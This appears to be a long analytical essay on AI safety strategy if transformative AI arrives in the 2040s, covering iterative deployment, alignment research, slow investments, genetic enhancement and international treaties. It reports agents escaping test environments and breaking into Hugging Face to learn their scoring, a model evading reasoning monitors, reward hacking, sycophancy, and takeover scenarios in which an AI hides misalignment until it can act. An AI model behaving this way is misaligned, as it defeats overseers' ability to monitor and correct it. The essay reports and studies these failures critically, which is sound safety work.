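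In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that they are "sitting on a time bomb" if they patch each symptom. The evidence so far is mixed. Stricter isolation and faster shutdowns treat symptoms. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company also changed how it trained Astra, and that monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks.

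凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) reported that Altman told a conference in November that the break-ins were part of a learning process and that the only known way to make AI safe is to confront reality. His argument is a reasonable defense of limited releases but a weaker one of the break-ins, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment and OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early warning signs could have prompted a faster response.

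Other developers can learn only from failures they hear about. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, and Google later confirmed one. If the first company to have such an accident had told the others promptly, they might have avoided some of theirs. California, which sued OpenAI in November, counts at least 80 cases in which the company's agents escaped test environments. OpenAI now lets employees flag incidents for possible publication, but its own Safety Advisory Group handles any disagreement. A legal duty to report would be more dependable, and over twenty years it would build a record that no single company could assemble.

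### When nobody can take a release back

OpenAI was able to withdraw its GPT-4o update in days, but no company can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. Those people can keep using a flawed version or remove its safeguards, and by 2045 twenty years of such models could be in circulation. A developer could offer a model only through its own servers for a year before publishing the weights, to allow time to find the worst problems. But waiting could also make defense harder. Hugging Face used open models to investigate the July break-in, and Willison thinks unequal access to strong models is making software harder to defend.

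Deploying AI in smaller steps doesn't necessarily make irreversible harm less likely. If each of three large steps carries a 5% risk of such harm, the total risk is about 14%. Twenty small steps with a 1% risk each have a total risk of about 18%. The twenty steps are safer overall only if each carries a risk below about 0.8%, so developers have to learn enough from each release to make the next one much safer.

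Competition leaves less time for that. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company with a three-month lead loses about 15% of it by stopping for two weeks. If transformative AI is twenty years away, companies will repeatedly have to decide whether to pause, and they are unlikely to remain cautious voluntarily unless their rivals must also stop. Customers may not reward caution either, since the users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

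A critic writing in The Hill compares iterative deployment to selling a drug with known safety problems so that people can get used to it. Drug companies have to show that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it, but they do so in stages, testing it on a few people and then on larger groups. Regulators keep watching for side effects after approval. The bigger difference is that a regulator decides whether a drug moves to the next stage, whereas AI companies mostly decide for themselves. Twenty years is long enough to build a regulator that could make that decision for AI.

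### The step that must work the first time

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* objects that OpenAI's plan to keep superintelligence from killing everyone rests on unproven assumptions. At some point a developer may build an AI that could take over. If that AI is misaligned, nobody will be able to withdraw it and try again, however many rounds of deployment came before. Experience with weaker systems may not show how it will behave, because they never had a realistic chance of taking over.

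Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that if progress is gradual, the dangerous system will closely resemble one that people have studied for a year. Developers can also increase a system's access in steps. An AI that could take over with control of a million computers might try with a hundred and fail, which would warn everyone. But an AI that could judge its chances well would have no reason to try early, and developers might mistake its good behavior for alignment. Nineteen years without a disaster would make that mistake easier, and governments might drop expensive checks just before they needed them.

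Astra behaved better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. It had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it could sometimes evade them when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in ordinary text, and most of the evidence comes from tests in which people told it to misbehave. Still, if new models keep getting harder to monitor, developers will learn less from watching each one, even over twenty years. Arrival in the 2040s would then help mainly by giving researchers time to find ways of checking a model that do not depend on what it writes.

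## Alignment research on current language models

Most alignment research studies large language models, which are transformer networks that learn first to predict human text (pretraining) and then from feedback and rewards. The newest ones reason in words before they answer. Several safety methods depend on how these models work, including reading their written reasoning. If the transformative AI of the 2040s has a different design, some of this research will no longer apply.

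Researchers have good reasons to study language models. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that they are the most generally capable AI systems, that developers build AI agents around them, and that they might direct robots too. Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks the field has taken this focus too far. In *Foom and doom 1* (2025), he guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He finds that many of them will say the methods might change, but answer every other question as if nothing will.

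### What each line of research depends on

| Line of research | What it relies on most | What would probably survive a change of design |
|---|---|---|
| Training from human or AI feedback | Pretraining on human text | Ways of collecting and predicting people's judgments |
| Reading written reasoning | Reasoning in ordinary language | Very little |
| Interpretability | Access to a trained neural network | Ways of testing an explanation, but few findings about particular models |
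| Behavioral evaluations | A system that can attempt set tasks | Isolated test environments, but few of the tasks |
| Theory of goals and learning | Assumptions about how any capable agent behaves | Nearly all of it, if the assumptions hold |

In feedback training, people or another AI compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. An AI judge can follow written principles. AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, mentions a principle that favors the answer closest to what a wise and peaceful person like Gandhi might say. The report calls such methods extremely brittle.

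Current alignment techniques may work as well as they do only because of pretraining. Byrnes (2025) illustrates this in *Foom & Doom 2* with invented numbers. A model's chance of solving a hard mathematical problem is 10^−50 before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after feedback training and 30% after further training that rewards correct answers. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement. On this view, feedback mostly selects among behaviors the model already picked up from human text, where kindness is usually sincere. An AI that learned all its behavior from rewards could read about Gandhi and understand his principles without any tendency to act on them.

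Methods that rely on reading a model's written reasoning are the most fragile. A system that planned by simulating outcomes as lists of numbers would produce no reasoning that people could read. Language models could also stop reasoning in readable words if companies found that something else worked better.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, and two recent results show how hard it is to predict what will transfer to later models. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that most neurons are understandable, contrary to the standard view that a single neuron often mixes unrelated concepts. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. In November, Anthropic's "Returning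 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

The finding should hold for most networks in 2045 if neurons specialize because of how neural networks learn in general, but it may not if they specialize because of something about language or transformers. Researchers could start testing this now by repeating the work on networks that control robots or play games. The standard view came partly from image-recognition networks, in which researchers had found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. So findings about one design can apply to another, and researchers can also overturn them even if designs don't change.

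Behavioral evaluations can in principle test any AI that can attempt a task. But today's tests mostly rely on a model's abilities staying fixed after training. Byrnes expects later systems to keep learning, so a system could fail a hacking test on Monday and work out the answer by Friday. Testers would have to repeat their evaluations for as long as the system ran.

Theoretical alignment research depends least on how an AI is designed. One well-known argument is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. This would apply to a transformer, a simulated brain or something nobody has thought of yet, but it offers developers little practical guidance for any of them.

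### Safety research from before chatbots

Research from before language models dominated the field gives us a way to check these guesses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) came out in June 2017, the same month Google researchers introduced the transformer. It describes training AI to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people pick the better of two short clips. They judged less than 1% of what the AI did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a complex new behavior. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes adding human demonstrations to this method. The resulting AI beat plain imitation in seven of nine games, but it sometimes exploited errors in the predicted reward.

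Five years after the first paper, OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT. The method carried over because it can be used on any kind of network whose behavior people can compare. Its main weakness also carried over: a model can learn to look successful to the people judging it without doing the task. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to grasp it. The GPT-4o update that flattered users in 2025 had a similar cause.

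The 2017 experiments are also a partial answer to Byrnes, since they show that feedback can teach behavior to an AI that has never read anything. They cannot show whether feedback would give such an AI good motives, because motives hardly mattered in a simulated robot.

Other work from that period has been much less useful. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that some learning algorithms do not train an AI to resist interruption, and showed how to modify others. Chatbot developers use different algorithms, so they cannot use the proof to predict whether their models will resist shutdown. Researchers also designed penalties for unwanted side effects and tested them in tiny grid worlds, where a program can list everything the AI has changed. Nobody can make such a list for a model that sends emails and edits software. MIRI spent years on a mathematical theory of idealized agents,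 but the theory has had little influence on how companies train models, and MIRI now works mainly on policy.

Concern about AI that follows the letter of its instructions but not their intent faded and then returned. Byrnes recalls a 2020 DeepMind list of such failures, including a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. After ChatGPT appeared, many researchers treated them almost as a joke, because language models usually understand what people mean. Companies then began training models heavily with rewards for correct answers, and by 2025 experienced users were complaining that the new models lied and cheated more. METR found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

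In these few cases, descriptions of problems lasted longer than solutions, and the solution that lasted best did not depend on a single algorithm. All of this happened within ten years, about half the time between now and 2045. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord observes that there were no transformers or large language models nine years before he wrote, and is less keen on any approach that depends on the details of today's world.

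### The case for a new paradigm

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from what he calls brain-like AGI. He argues that the human cortex is a fairly uniform learning system, and that people with essentially the same brains invented farming, science and rockets without anyone to copy. Children with no language to imitate have also created their own, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. He concludes that a much more powerful learning algorithm must exist, and he thinks it is simple enough for someone to find. It would learn from rewards and plan with a model of the world. The most similar existing program is DeepMind's MuZero, which mastered chess, Go and Atari games without being told the rules.

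Byrnes tends to say that this is 5 to 25 years away, which means 2030 to 2050 if counted from 2025. He thinks that once such an AI did anything impressive, researchers might need no more than 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. If he is right, safety researchers would have at most two years between noticing the new design and facing its most dangerous form, so they would have to prepare while the design still looked irrelevant.

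Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also thinks language models are the wrong path. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta and raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs, a company that builds "world models". According to slides by LeCun (2026), an agent based on a language model goes straight from a situation to an action, whereas AMI's systems predict what each action would lead to and search for a sequence of actions that achieves the task.

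Byrnes and LeCun disagree about what this means for safety. At Brown University (2026), LeCun said that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are safe by design, unlike language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he blames the 2026 break-ins on badly designed test environments. Byrnes, pressed for a number, puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%. Yet both men describe a machine that searches for the actions that best meet its objective. Byrnes has the better argument, because a system that foresees harm will avoid it only if its objective counts the harm as bad. LeCun would build guardrails into the objective, but nobody has shown how to write ones that a superintelligent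 planner could not get around.

In early 2025, 76% of the 475 people in an AAAI survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*). The panel behind the survey saw weaknesses in language models' long-term planning, continual learning and memory. But someone who thought language models needed only one modest addition could also have answered "unlikely". About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and the Cambridge researcher Sean O hEigeartaigh has suggested that people who believe in current techniques are more likely to work for AI companies (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*).

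Language models have since done much more than most skeptics expected. In 2025 a reader who works a lot with mathematics complained, in the comments on Byrnes's essay, that OpenAI's o3 model gave a false proof at least 95% of the time when asked for anything nontrivial. AI has since solved hundreds of important open problems. In November 2026 it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of a problem whose solution might be elegant and still take a very long time to find. If language models can help find such a proof, they may also help find the algorithm that Byrnes thinks is missing, perhaps well before the 2040s.

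Byrnes and LeCun have both conceded some of this. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes said in February that he no longer predicts a "plateau" and would probably have been surprised by how much language models can do. He still expects them to struggle in areas that no person has written about. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that language models excel at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. He added that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. The new proofs are strong evidence that language models do more than repeat what people have written, but weaker evidence about work that is hard to check, such as Byrnes's example of founding a company and taking it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

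If transformative AI arrived in the 2040s, that would be evidence that it needed a new paradigm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it needs one, and that the probability of arrival in the 2040s is 30% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Arrival in the 2040s would then raise the chance that it needed a new paradigm from 30% to 56%. These inputs are illustrative, and the inference would be much weaker if a moratorium had caused the delay.

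### Whether today's AI is unusually safe

Taylor and MacAskill expect the risk of an AI takeover to be lower overall if AI arrives later, but they give one important reason why it might be higher. Today's models gain a deep understanding of human values from text, which makes it easier to train them to act on those values. It would be much harder to teach these values to an AI that had learned from scratch to win strategy games. If transformative AI arrives soon, it will probably be a language model and have this advantage, but if it arrives in the 2040s, it may not.

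The advantage could also fade without a new paradigm. Byrnes thinks feedback cannot distinguish an AI that is kind from one that acts kind only until it has a chance to do harm, because both behave well in training. He argues that human text favors the first type, but that rewarding success by any means favors the second. Twenty more years of such rewards could leave a language model with little of what it learned from people. One of his readers suggested, more hopefully, that an AI that really resembled a brain might be altruistic for the same reasons some people are. Byrnes is trying to work out how human social instincts produce kindness so that programmers could build something similar into an AI's rewards, but he says the problem is unsolved.

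### What current research could still contribute

Language models may develop into transformative AI, even if it doesn't arrive until the 2040s. They could acquire memory, planning and continual learning one at a time while still being trained first on human text. In that case, most feedback research would remain useful, and abandoning it would have been a serious mistake.

If transformative AI has a different design, well-aligned language models could still help to make it safe. Byrnes welcomes their help but expects them to remain tools, like a programming environment or a search engine. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that language models are already more than that. Byrnes's stronger objection is that people have often been impressed by alignment ideas that turned out to be wrong, so an AI that aims to impress its users could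 produce many more of them. Research that makes today's models honest about the weaknesses of their own ideas would therefore remain useful whatever design came next.

Researchers' skills also stay useful for longer than their methods. Of the six researchers who wrote the 2017 paper, Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, Tom Brown helped found it, and Jan Leike joined it after leading alignment research at OpenAI. Their experience with Atari games was useful for work on chatbots even where the code was not. Companies that have learned to isolate a dangerous model and investigate its failures could apply much of that experience to a different kind of AI.

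### How to shift the work, and what it would cost

A later date makes theory more attractive by giving it time to mature, but MIRI's experience shows that a theory can be correct and still go unused. The best candidates make predictions that people can test on several kinds of small systems. Applied researchers could also try each new safety method on at least one AI that is not a language model, such as a robot controller that learned from rewards. This would take few resources and would show early which methods depend on human text. Byrnes's research on social instincts could be extremely valuable if the new paradigm is brain-like, but much less so if it isn't.

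Funders should be careful that grants meant to prepare for a new kind of AI don't help someone build it. Byrnes warns that nearly everyone he knows of who is trying to build a more powerful paradigm describes the work in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness".

Suppose 95% of alignment effort now goes to language models, and the field cuts this to 80%. Effort on other designs and general theory then rises from 5% to 20%, which is two doublings, while effort on language models falls by about a quarter of a doubling. If each doubling is worth the same, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the shift is worthwhile when the chance that transformative AI has a different design is above 11%. If we give the language-model case triple weight, as Levin does for the years before 2029, the threshold rises to 27%.

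If each doubling cut the risk of a takeover by two percentage points, this shift would raise the risk by half a point if language models became transformative in 2029, and lower it by four points if another design did so in 2045. The increase in the 2029 case could be larger, because a good interpretability researcher may be a mediocre theorist and would need time to retrain. But few people would have to move, because the field would reach the same split if it grew by 19% and all the newcomers worked on theory or other designs.

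## Investments that pay off slowly

Someone who starts a doctorate in AI safety in 2027 will probably finish around 2033. That is too late if transformative AI arrives in 2029, but if it arrives in 2045, they could have spent twelve years doing research and training others. Many other projects yield little for five years or more and then a great deal. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord lists several, including founding a research field, building a movement and rising through the ranks of a government. The times in the table are rough.

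| Investment | Time to first important result | What it produces | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New research field | 5 to 10 years | Shared questions, and experts whom governments can hire | Its founders pick the wrong questions |
| Doctorate | 5 to 6 years in the United States | A trained researcher | The student drops out, or takes a job speeding up AI |
| Government career | 10 to 20 years | Senior officials who understand AI | A new administration dismisses them |
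| Book or public education | About 5 years | Recruits and public understanding | Few people read it, or its predictions fail |
| Foundational research | 10 to 25 years | Methods nobody could have planned | Nobody finds a use for it |
| Secure hardware | 5 to 10 years | Chips that can prove where they are or what they are running | Rivals build chips without the feature |
| Saved money | Whenever the funder chooses | The means to pay for the best projects of the time | AI arrives before the funder has spent it |

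AI governance, the study of how institutions should control AI, has grown quickly for a new field. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. Hundreds of people now work on AI governance, and many governments want their help. Dafoe wrote an influential research agenda for the field in 2018 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The institute closed in 2024 after a long dispute with the university. Its former researchers carried on elsewhere, which shows that a field can outlast the organization where it began.

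Government careers are more exposed to politics. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed some of the AI specialists the government had recently recruited. An expert can join an agency on a fellowship within a year, but officials who draft budgets or negotiate with other countries have usually worked their way up for a decade or two.

Even a successful book can take years to have an effect. Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, about the harm pesticides do, in 1962, and the United States banned most uses of DDT ten years later. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now considers it one of the best things he has done, because many people working on the largest risks tell him it inspired them. But he worries that if many years pass without transformative AI, the public will dismiss everyone who warned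 about it. A book that implies a date could make that worse.

Foundational research can take longer still. Researchers popularized backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, in 1986, but such networks did not win a major image-recognition contest decisively until 2012. AI might also overtake today's theorists. A model in 2030 could finish in a week a proof that would take a person until 2035, so choosing research questions may be a safer investment than answering them.

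Secure hardware takes years to design and then has to replace what people already own. An industry group formed in 2003 to standardize a security chip for personal computers, but Microsoft did not require one for a new version of Windows until 2021. AI chips wear out faster than personal computers, so if every new one had a security feature from 2031, nearly all working AI chips would have it by about 2037, in time for the 2040s. A flaw in that feature could take just as long to remove.

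### How far growth can compound

Investments that pay off slowly look best when they grow. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, supplies many of the people and much of the money for AI safety. Taylor and MacAskill report that the movement has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by 1.6 to 3.1 in five years and by 6.7 to 87 in twenty.

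The top figure is not believable. Donors had committed about $29.5 billion to the movement by 2021, excluding money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Growth of 25% a year would turn that into $2.6 trillion by 2041, more than four times what all Americans gave to charity in 2024. Such growth can also reverse quickly. FTX accounted for another $16.5 billion, over a third of the combined total, and collapsed in 2022.

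The number of people in the field could grow further before it hit a limit. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, with a range of 200 to 1,000. At 25% a year, 400 people would become about 35,000 by 2042. Universities and companies could employ that many, but training them would be difficult because a field that grows this fast always has more beginners than experienced people.

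Growth also tends to slow with size. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities. It began with 23 members, passed 1,000 in about 2015 and now has more than 10,000. Its growth averaged nearly 90% a year in the first six years and about 23% a year since. The organization is a success, and Ord thinks he has had thousands of times the impact he would have had through his own giving alone. But people forget the similar organizations that closed, so a new founder should expect much less.

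Headcounts leave out people who have quit, but they include people who have burned out or drifted toward less useful work. If these losses take five percentage points off yearly growth, the range for how much resources multiply over twenty years falls to between 2.7 and 38. If growth also slows steadily, from 20% in the first year to 1% in the twentieth, resources multiply by about seven.

Sevenfold growth in resources may yield less than seven times the impact. In Cotton-Barratt's model, where each doubling of effort adds the same chance of success, growing 87-fold adds only 2.3 times as much chance as growing 6.7-fold. Spending by others can also reduce a funder's impact. Taylor and MacAskill expect governments and other donors to spend far more on preventing an AI takeover if they have longer to notice the danger. Suppose one funder's resources grow sevenfold while everyone's combined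 effort grows tenfold. Each dollar then does about a tenth as much good, so although the world is safer, the funder has only 70% of the impact it could have had at the start. Compounding therefore favors work that others are unlikely to take up later.

### Saving money to give later

Philip Trammell, an economist who has worked at Oxford, made the best-known case for what he calls patient philanthropy. Most people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, which is partly why borrowers pay interest. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live can invest the money, collect the interest and help more people later. At a 5% return after inflation, $1 million becomes $1.3 million in five years and $2.7 million in twenty.

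How much to save depends on the risk that the money will become useless. In a simple version of such models, where each doubling of yearly spending adds the same amount of good, a funder should spend a share of its capital each year equal to its discount rate. If the only risk it sees is a 0.5% yearly chance of losing the fund, it should spend 0.5% a year. If it also sees a 5% yearly chance that transformative AI will arrive and make the money useless, it should spend about 5.5%. Cook and Corlouer recommended spending even faster, at 10% a year, for a median date of 2050.

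Critics doubt that a fund will keep its purpose for long, or that the purpose will still make sense. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, which the cities were to lend to young tradesmen and let grow for 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2.3 million, but the apprenticeship system they were meant to support had mostly disappeared.

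Another objection is that spending money on training people now could bring higher returns than investing it in the stock market. If $1 million spent on fellowships in 2027 produces researchers who later train others, the benefit may grow faster than 5% a year. This is an argument against saving money, not against patience, since fellowships are also a long-term investment. Savings are more flexible, though, so a sensible funder who expects transformative AI in the 2040s would probably both save and fund training, starting with fields that are still small.

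### Making people more intelligent

The most disputed slow investment is human intelligence enhancement, which aims to produce people better able to handle AI than anyone alive today. Its leading advocate, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering. His *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) compares people trying to align AI with ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon. He argues that if the problem is that hard, a moratorium only postpones disaster unless someone uses the time to make humanity more capable. He adds that hardly anyone works on enhancement, so one more person makes a large difference.

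Benson-Tilsen concedes that changing the genes of future children is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, so his case depends on AGI arriving later. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and enhanced people would end the danger fifty years from now. Ending it ten years sooner would prevent a catastrophe if AGI would otherwise have arrived during those ten years, which has a probability of 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5%. With a 10% yearly chance, the probability is still about 1%.

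This calculation assumes that AGI is always catastrophic before enhancement and never afterwards. If enhancement had only a one-in-ten chance of ending the danger, the 5% would fall to 0.5%. More importantly, almost none of the benefit would come in time for the 2040s, because anyone who will be a 25-year-old researcher in 2049 was born by 2024. Genetic enhancement could matter only if AI arrived well after 2050, as it does in much of the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast, or if governments delayed AI for decades.

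Kokotajlo doubts that enhancing human intelligence would help even on a longer timeline. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a reader asked why the longer shutdown, Plan S, did not include enhancement. Kokotajlo replied that raising the whole world's intelligence by 45 IQ points (three standard deviations) would take at least 40 years, because most parents would wait until the first enhanced children had grown up, and that it was very unlikely even within 60. He also pointed out that many people racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent, so smarter people might race faster. He would put as much hope in better public reasoning or reliable lie detectors.

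The reader answered that if everyone were 45 IQ points less intelligent, nobody would have noticed the danger of AI. This is a good reason to think that a very large increase in intelligence across the whole population would help. It is much weaker evidence that a few thousand gifted children would help, and that is the most anyone could expect by the 2050s.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but nobody knows how to do it. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an adult program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects progress to take decades, because each experiment lasts months or years, and adult brains are hard to reach and less adaptable. A co-author of a well-known proposal to edit adults' genes wrote in the Plan A discussion that the proposal had been far too optimistic.

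### What genetics now permits

Some companies already let couples using in vitro fertilization (IVF) compare their embryos' polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Professional societies warn that this screening is not ready for clinical use, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*.

The expected gain depends on how much siblings' scores vary and how well those scores predict differences between siblings, as *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains. An academic score described in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* accounts for 12% of the variation in general cognitive ability at age 25. The screening company Herasight reports 16.4% for its own score in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic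 predictor of general cognitive ability*, though it has not released enough detail for outsiders to verify that figure. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, a score one standard deviation higher went with a test result 0.355 standard deviations higher. Siblings' scores spread about 0.71 times as widely as the population's, so the average gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is roughly:

15 IQ points × 0.355 × 0.71 × E

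E is how many standard deviations the best embryo typically is above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten, which gives gains of about 4 and 6 points. The gain could be somewhat larger if the test was a noisy measure of intelligence. Merchant, a scholar at UC Davis, objects that such scores partly reflect childhood wealth and apply mainly to people of European ancestry. The comparison of siblings answers much of the first objection but not the second, since siblings usually grow up in the same home.

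Selection therefore falls far short of 45 points. Larger gains would require editing many genes at once or breeding several generations of cells in the laboratory. In September 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported editing three genes in single-cell embryos. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that in some experiments every cell carried the intended change. But the editing also deleted large pieces of chromosomes in some embryos and left others with different changes in different cells. Doctors can safely test only a few cells before implanting an embryo, so they could miss such errors. Egli concluded that the method is not safe for making babies. It also targeted only three genes, whereas intelligence depends on thousands of variants.

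American law is also an obstacle. For about a decade, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). The startup Origin Genomics hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, 2026). In 2025, the leaders of three gene-therapy organizations estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than ten years. If doctors started the first such pregnancies in 2037, the children would be about seven in 2045.

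### The ethical objections

Children cannot consent to being edited, and they would pass any mistake on to their own children. Some objections would remain even if editing were perfectly safe. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that parents might edit their children reluctantly, because other parents were doing it. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination feeling obliged to change a child's skin color. Rich families could also buy advantages that their descendants inherit, and choosing which traits to remove implies a judgment about which lives are worth living. In the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilized tens of thousands of people in the name of improving heredity.

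Advocates reply that parents would choose freely and that the same methods could prevent terrible diseases. Benson-Tilsen opposes coercion and wants the technology to be cheap enough for everyone. This answers the comparison with forced sterilization better than it answers Hurlbut's concern about reluctant parents, whom no government is coercing. The medical case for editing is also fairly narrow. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders found that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples whose embryos would all inherit the disorder; other couples can screen their embryos instead. Some scientists worry that Americans are becoming more accepting of editing for enhancement, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

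The danger of AI adds little to the case for taking the risks of human enhancement now. Enhancement would come too late to help in the 2040s, and children born to solve their elders' problem would face an expectation they never agreed to.

### If AI arrives early

A slow investment can still be useful if transformative AI arrives in 2029. A doctoral student who spends the first two years testing current models would have results to share by then, but one who spends them on a theory for the 2040s might not. A junior official could explain a new system to a minister, even without the authority to make decisions. A half-written book could become a series of articles. An unfinished chip design, however, would probably be worthless, and research on embryos could help only medicine.

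The people who made these investments would also have lost the chance to do more urgent work. The loss is greatest for experienced researchers and policymakers, and smaller for students who would have needed two years of training anyway. For movements and new fields, the loss is somewhere in between, because even a small group of people who know and trust one another can respond faster than strangers.

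Saved money would keep its value but would be hard to spend well at short notice. A funder could prepare by asking the organizations it trusts what they would do with ten times their budget, and updating the answers every year. That would take a few weeks of staff time, and the money could stay invested until 2045 if nobody needed it sooner.

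## Treaties and international agencies

Diplomats may also need ten years to write a treaty, and the agency that enforces it needs several more to hire inspectors and learn how countries cheat. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, a treaty that governments start negotiating now will probably come too late. If it arrives in 2045, governments have enough time, but the countries, companies and technology that the treaty has to cover will keep changing during the negotiations.

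### Four kinds of institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes most of the proposed bodies. An inspection agency would check whether countries keep to agreed limits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. A standards body would write safety rules and help countries apply them. Ho and colleagues would let one organization do both jobs. They suggest that governments could persuade countries to join by refusing AI imports from those that fall short of the standards, just as governments can ban flights from countries that don't meet international aviation safety standards.

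A benefit-sharing body would buy or build advanced AI for countries that cannot afford it, much as the organization Gavi buys vaccines. It could offer access to countries in return for their accepting safety rules. But a general-purpose system that is useful for medicine may also be useful for weapons, and many poor countries would need better infrastructure and training before they gained much from advanced AI.

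A joint laboratory would bring together researchers from many countries. Ho and colleagues propose one that works only on safety, while some of the treaty proposals that cap compute would make a joint laboratory the only place allowed to build the most powerful systems. Such laboratories can take a long time to set up. The European physics laboratory CERN was legally established less than five years after a French physicist proposed it in 1949. The fusion project ITER took 22 years, from 1985 to 2007, and its first experiments are not due until 2034. If governments proposed a joint AI laboratory today, it would exist by 2031 at CERN's pace and by 2048 at ITER's. Data centers are much easier to build than fusion reactors, but the partners would still have to agree on who pays, who has access and who controls the results.

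### From proposal to working inspections

Governments first have to agree on the facts. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Formal talks on what became the Montreal Protocol did not begin until December 1986, after British scientists had found a hole in the layer over Antarctica, but they took only nine months.

After signing, each country ratifies the treaty under its own law, which in the United States requires the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The treaty takes effect once enough countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs all 44 countries listed in it. Even if each had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that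 all 44 would is only 41%.

The agency then needs staff and tools. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962, five years after its founding. Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention started within about two months of the treaty taking effect, because governments had spent the four years since its signing preparing for inspections.

Treaty enforcement can fail the first time a country seriously tests it. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared, but they learned of a large secret weapons program only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997, forty years after the agency was founded, its members approved an additional agreement that gives inspectors much wider access in countries that accept it.

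### How long earlier treaties took

The last column shows when a treaty proposed in December 2026 would take effect if it moved at the same pace.

| Agreement | First proposal | Open for signature | In force | Years from proposal to force | Same pace from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3.6 | 2030 |
| Montreal Protocol | April 1983 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 5.7 | 2032 |
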